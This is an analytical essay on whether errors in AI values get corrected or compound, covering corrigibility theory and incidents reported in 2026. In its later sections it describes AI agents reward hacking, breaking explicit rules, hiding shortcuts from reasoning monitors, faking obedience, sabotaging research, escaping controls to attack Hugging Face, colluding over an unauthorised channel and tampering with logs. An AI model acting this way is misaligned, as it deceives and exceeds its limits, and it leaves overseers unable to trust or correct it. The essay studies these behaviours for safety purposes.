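Researchers disagree about how much precision they need. Discussing AI safety in general with Wei Dai in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) said that an adequate solution would very likely be okay even if nobody had formalised it. Dai replied that theory also helps people be less confused when they think informally. Both points apply here. Nobody needs an exact threshold to object to slavery in the mines, but a developer who hasn't distinguished a future from its features could easily assume that people would like a world because they like ten of its policies. Großmann also accepts that people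 can build useful systems with conflicting objectives, though they will have to keep choosing between those objectives.

Borderline cases matter more if a powerful AI treats approval as a condition to satisfy while it pursues something else, because it may then do just enough for the future to count as good. Designers who use a vague target therefore need a margin of safety. If 60 percent approval is enough, they might aim for 80.

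### Futures that pass on every reading

A cautious developer might try to avoid the six choices by aiming only at futures that pass on every reasonable reading of the target. This is easier for two of the choices, because a future that meets the strictest reading also meets the looser ones. A future with 90 percent approval also has a simple majority, and a future in which nobody is wretched meets every looser limit on how badly a minority may fare. The other choices are harder to avoid this way because their readings can conflict. For example, a future can please the people of 2100 but not those of today, or the reverse.

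Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule for an AI that can influence one person. The AI may follow a policy $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward expected from the policy $\pi$, as judged by the person in state of mind $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The rule requires that every version of the person that could come about judge the AI's actions to be at least as good as inaction. It stops Bob's AI from showing him conspiracy theories, but it also stops the AI from offering him the exercise classes, because both cases have the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues warn that inaction may often be the only policy that satisfies the rule.

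A rule that required this of everybody would be stricter still. Inaction would always pass, since it is exactly as good as itself, but passing wouldn't make it good, because children would keep dying of malaria if an AI could cure it and did nothing.

A modest future might do better. Suppose AI has cured most diseases and ended hunger. People who want to work can find work, elections are honest, nobody has to use AI, and humanity has postponed its decisions about digital minds and other galaxies. Most people alive today would probably prefer this to the present world, and the people living in it would probably like it too. Nobody is hiding anything from them, so more information shouldn't change many minds. But on a linear view, this future is nearly worthless compared with the best feasible one unless people later make good use of those galaxies. No one knows how many people would find one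 of its features intolerable, either. This future could count as one "most people judge good" on most readings of the phrase, but it is hard to think of any future that would satisfy every reading.

Agreement across readings is more useful for rejecting and comparing futures than for selecting a single one. A future in which AI enslaves all of humanity fails on any reading that counts the judgments of the enslaved people and assumes they know the truth. If two futures differ only in how many children die of malaria, the one with fewer deaths is better on nearly any reading. Such judgments could rule out much of what a powerful AI might do, though more than one future would remain.

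To go further, people would have to make some of the choices, perhaps by a fair procedure of the kind Gabriel describes. They can leave the exact majority undecided for a while, and probably the status of digital minds too, as long as nobody creates any. But they have to make two choices before a powerful AI starts pursuing the target. The judges must include people who are alive now, or the AI could succeed by replacing them. Their approval must also rest on true information, or the AI could succeed by creating a siren world.

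## Whether early errors are corrected or grow

Developers who can't tell whether an AI's objective is close enough to what people want might hope to find out by using it. If people can keep fixing what goes wrong, the first powerful AI only has to be good enough to let them. But small early mistakes could determine the future if they persist or multiply.

### Why a corrigible AI might improve

Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for the hopeful view in *Corrigibility* (2017). He observes that an agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its preferences. An AI with a distorted version of human values would therefore pass on the distortion, and might add new ones. But a corrigible AI, which accepts correction, would want its successors to share its overseer's preferences, including those the AI doesn't yet understand.

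Suppose a hospital's AI believes the director cares most about short waiting times, when she cares more about preventing deaths. She asks it to help design its replacement. If the AI valued short waits for their own sake, it would design a replacement that did too. A corrigible AI would ask her to check the new objective, because even with a rough idea of what she wants, it can tell that she would want it to understand her more accurately.

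Christiano contrasts two pictures of a series of AIs that design one another. In one, they walk along a balance beam and could fall off at any moment. In the other, they walk along the bottom of a ravine, whose sides guide them back if they stray. He thinks the ravine is wide, because an AI needs little insight into people to predict that they want the off switch to work and don't want it to deceive them.

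The AI's reason for accepting correction matters. If it pursues its own idea of the director's long-term values and lets her correct it only as a means to that end, a slight error in its idea makes them adversaries, and it may resist the correction it needs. Christiano's ravine applies to AIs that accept correction because the overseer currently wants them to.

He calls the argument informal. He grants that some tiny changes to a mind would knock it off the path, and hopes to build AIs in which such changes are unlikely. He also concedes that an AI that learns corrigibility from examples may not apply it reliably in new situations.

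### What correction requires

The hospital director can correct her AI only if several things are true, and any of them could fail:

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Honest reporting | The AI hides a fault, or doesn't know about it |
| Competent overseers | People can't judge work that is beyond them, or they choose a bad remedy |
| Time | The AI changes the world, or designs its successor, faster than people can check |
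| No lock-in | People lose the power to change the AI, or can no longer manage without it |

A mathematical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell makes some of these conditions more precise. Their theorem about unlimited losses applies to a robot whose objective never changes. In another version of their model, a person looks at the world at regular intervals and keeps the robot's proxy objective, replaces it, or switches the robot off.

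The person should build each proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which for attribute $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

This measures how much people would gain from a little more of the attribute, relative to the resources it uses. As before, raising such a proxy is guaranteed to help only for a while. But if the person replaces the proxy before that period ends, the gains continue until no choice of proxy attributes is clearly better than the rest.

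In their content recommender example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true value of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement by 1 each between reviews, the true value climbs to 17.6, 18.8, 19.7 and finally 20, when the designers switch it off.

Now suppose it works six times as fast. By the first review, revenue and engagement have reached 7, diversity and well-being have fallen to 1, and the value is back to 16. The designers tell it to raise diversity and well-being instead, and by the next review all four are back where they started. The designers could go on correcting the objective forever and find no improvement at any review.

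The guarantee also requires that the robot not waste resources. Otherwise it could destroy a lot of diversity for very little revenue before the first review, and the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. The person in the model can also see the true state of the world and knows what matters most in it. A company that relied on the recommender's own reports about well-being might have neither advantage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective.

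The result is stronger for a robot that can hold every attribute outside its current proxy steady. If the person repeatedly gives it a proxy containing the most and least sensitive attributes, the world approaches the best possible state, even though every objective the robot receives may be incomplete. This is a strong theoretical reason not to conclude that an AI with imperfect values must lead to a bad future.

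### Correction as a stated aim

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, reflects a similar hope. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI during the current period of development, because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. Claude may disagree or refuse to help with something it finds wrong, but it should not use lies or sabotage to resist correction.

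The constitution aims to leave people in a good position to correct mistakes, since they may not handle the arrival of powerful AI perfectly. MacAskill's viatopia is a similar aim for society as a whole. This shows that a leading developer has adopted the weaker target, but a written aim is not evidence that training achieves it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* notes that written principles can guide a model only if it understands words like "helpful" and "harmless". The model also has to act on those principles.

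### Faults that tests don't reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a reply to Christiano, compares AI developers to people building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. The builders will soon fix the leaks. But their customer wants a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they also have to calculate what waves and salt will do to parts that worked perfectly on the lake.

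Shipbuilders know enough to make those calculations, but AI developers know much less about how training affects behaviour in situations very different from those in training. An AI might meet its equivalent of the storm after it has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it acts as it does. It might then discover a wish that it had no reason to consider before, as a person might discover political ambitions only after becoming rich. Or, if it had behaved well by imagining a supervisor's objections, it might have become clever enough to out-argue the imaginary supervisor every time.

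Honesty doesn't remove this problem, because the AI may not know about the wish either. Retraining can also hide a fault. If developers train against an example of bad behaviour, the behaviour will probably stop whether or not they have fixed its cause, and they will have lost their evidence that something was wrong.

The reply concludes, too confidently, that this way of building advanced AI is almost guaranteed to fail. Its estimate rests on imagined faults that would pass every test, and it acknowledges that a search for such faults may turn up many implausible ones. But it identifies a real gap in the case for correction. Developers who have fixed a hundred faults have good evidence that they can fix the faults they find, but much weaker evidence about faults they haven't found.

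### Errors passed from one AI to the next

A simple formula shows how much this gap could matter when each AI helps to train its successor. Let $e_n$ be the amount of error in generation $n$, $r$ the share that survives into the next generation, and $c$ the new error that each generation adds:

$$e_{n+1}=r\,e_n+c$$

Suppose there is no error at first and each generation adds one unit of new error, so that $c=1$. If people and AI together remove half of the inherited error in each generation, so that $r=0.5$, the total stays below 2. If each AI instead increases the error it inherits by 10%, so that $r=1.1$, the total reaches about 57 after 20 generations.

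Christiano in effect expects corrigible AI to keep $r$ below 1, but $r$ may not be the same for every error. Suppose that a tenth of the new error is of a kind that no test reveals, so all of it survives. After 20 generations the hidden error amounts to 2, while the visible error has settled at 1.8. The hidden part keeps growing even though people are still halving everything they can see. (All these numbers are invented.)

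Some experiments show that errors can spread. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that 1 to 5 percent bad training data was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas. It also studies "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they add to their own memories and tools. Großmann cites 2025 experiments by Han and colleagues suggesting that deviations can spread as agents repeatedly adapt themselves. These results make drift a serious possibility, but they don't give a value for $r$, which also depends on how well people check each model before it helps make another.

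### Losing the power to make changes

An AI could take away people's power to correct it, but people could also give that power up. A government might make its military AI impossible to reprogram so that no enemy could tamper with it. Or a country might let AI run its hospitals and power stations for so long that the country couldn't manage a day without it. In either case, people might know about a fault and still be unable to remove it.

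People may have good reasons for wanting a system that is hard to change. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that an AI enforcing a treaty between two parties can't accept correction from either of them. Another suggestion in the discussion was to put such an AI under a court's control, but somebody would then have to design a court that both sides trusted. Forethought hopes that people with different values will make bargains, and those bargains may need this kind of enforcement.

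Lock-in matters most when it happens early. In the example where people halve the error each time, the error is harmless if they can live with it while they work on it. But if an AI with that error gains permanent control, they can no longer halve it again.

### Well-behaved agents in harmful groups

Even if every AI reports its own faults, a group of them may cause harm that no single member would think to report. Großmann cites several experiments from 2026. De Marzo and colleagues called an agent aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could drive a population to the opposite one. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal, but private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group. Bajaj and colleagues substantially altered a group's decisions just by changing the order in which its members interacted.

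Großmann also describes a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018). When a computer system sends more police to a district, officers observe more crime there, so the system sends even more. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. The system constantly updates its estimates, but the updates make its error grow. Correcting the error therefore requires feedback that is not only regular but also shows what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

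Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose", so people have to establish it separately for individual systems, groups of systems, and the societies in which those groups operate. He therefore wants people to monitor the effects of AI continuously, and developers and institutions to adapt quickly when they find harm.

This is itself a proposal to correct errors as they appear. Großmann's argument is stronger against certifying an AI as safe once and for all than against starting with an imperfect one. But the problem it describes does make correction harder, because developers can retrain a model that lies but may not know whom or what to change when a thousand honest models produce a bad result together.

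### How often current models cheat

In late 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI agents behave in its tests. One test measures reward hacking, or getting a good score without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent.

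Gray Swan funds this work itself, so it is more independent than most published safety results. But its figures are rates in chosen scenarios, not in everyday use. Most ordinary tasks may give less incentive to cheat than these scenarios do, though difficult ones could give more.

Results depend heavily on the choice of test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was still the lowest rate of any model tested, and the next lowest was 39 percent. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

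Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google's new model recognises evaluations much more often than its predecessors, though it is unclear how much this affects the results. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests.

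The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests. It counts actions that go outside the permitted scope or break an explicit rule, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz gives the institute's rates of attempted cheating as 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

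These models often recognised the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a forbidden action and then carry it out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Christiano may well be right that an AI can easily predict what its overseers would object to, but these results show that the AI must also care about the objection.

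### Penalties that hide a fault

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so people have a chance to spot a bad plan. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning too.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent rarer, but features of the model's solutions that suggested cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

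If shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The experiment is good evidence that correction can damage honest reporting, and that developers can detect the damage if they measure behaviour separately from what a model writes.

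The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a related problem that Anthropic encountered in 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks. It learned to cheat, but it also began to fake obedience and sabotage research into misalignment, without being trained to do either. Training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not when it was programming.

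The researchers found that the first correction had left a hidden fault, and they developed a stranger remedy that worked much better. When they told the model during training that cheating was allowed, it no longer seemed to connect cheating with deception and sabotage, and those behaviours became much rarer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised part of its own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI had reduced safeguards for a cybersecurity test, but it describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

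In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what AI agents did and why. OpenAI let outside researchers spend six days on its premises for the investigation. According to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be working separately, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt adds that the agents found a way to cheat on every problem in the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

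Großmann quotes the reasoning of one agent that recognised the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it". This fits his worry about groups, though these agents were not well aligned to begin with.

The incident tested several conditions for correction. The agents made progress in hours, but OpenAI seems to have discovered its models' involvement only several days after Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. People did keep the power to intervene, and OpenAI slowed some research and strengthened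 its monitoring.

A single incident can show what AI agents are capable of, but not how often they do it. *The Hugging Face Incident* also lists mitigating factors. The agents were taking a hacking test with some of their usual restrictions turned off, and OpenAI may have set up the test environment badly. These factors don't explain why so many agents attacked a company unrelated to their task.

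Anthropic then checked its own tests. Mowshowitz reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the company found 141,006 runs in which a model had full internet access by mistake. In three of those runs, models broke into real companies. In one, the model identified the target as real and stopped by itself, while in the other two it continued.

### How rare failures have to be

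Three runs in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, which sounds reassuring until one remembers how many times companies run their models. If an AI fails at each task with probability $p$, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ tasks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate per task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% | over 99.9% |
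| 4.1% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the same failure rate applied to 100 tasks, the best score on Gray Swan's test would give a 55 percent chance of at least one failure. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan giving a similar reason for wanting a rate "very close to 0%". Agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work.

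Whether a failure rate is tolerable also depends on whether people can undo the failures. If an AI writes a thousand product descriptions and invents a detail in eight of them, an editor can fix the eight. But if an AI does a million tasks and a failure in any of them would be irreversible, its failure rate would have to be about one in 100 million to keep the chance of even one failure below 1 percent. A stable rate can also become less tolerable over time. UK AISI warns that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm.

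Failures may not be independent, either. Suppose a hundred copies of a model all fail together in circumstances that arise 0.8 percent of the time. The average number of failures is the same as before, but now there is a 0.8 percent chance that all hundred fail at once. This makes disasters rarer if any single failure would be a disaster, but it is worse if one failure is harmless and a hundred AIs acting together could overwhelm the people trying to stop them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were exchanging messages, so their failures were not independent.

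### How optimists and pessimists read the evidence

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on the study of heavy-tailed errors, left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. He told Transformer that alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any new model to gain a sudden decisive advantage, since models are expensive to build and progress has been smooth. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme for a British government agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

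Both spoke before the attack on Hugging Face, but an optimist could interpret the later evidence the same way. The attack did limited damage, and people investigated it and changed their practices. Some developers have reduced cheating to a few percent in tests where other companies' models still cheat more than half the time. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an earlier collection, includes no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

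Pessimists see a series of increasingly serious warnings. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Mowshowitz thinks better containment won't be enough, because the real failure was in training and nobody knows how to fix it.

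The low cheating scores are inconclusive. A model could score 0.8 percent because its training has made it honest, or because it recognises most of the tests. Google's experiment shows why developers shouldn't assume a model is honest when its reasoning looks clean. Anthropic's experiment gives the optimists a better argument, because researchers there found a fault that one correction had hidden and then greatly reduced it.

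But the optimists' evidence comes almost entirely from models whose work people can still check, at least with help. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and favours improving safeguards step by step, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to fail once models are superhuman. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and much more investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to about 7 percent.
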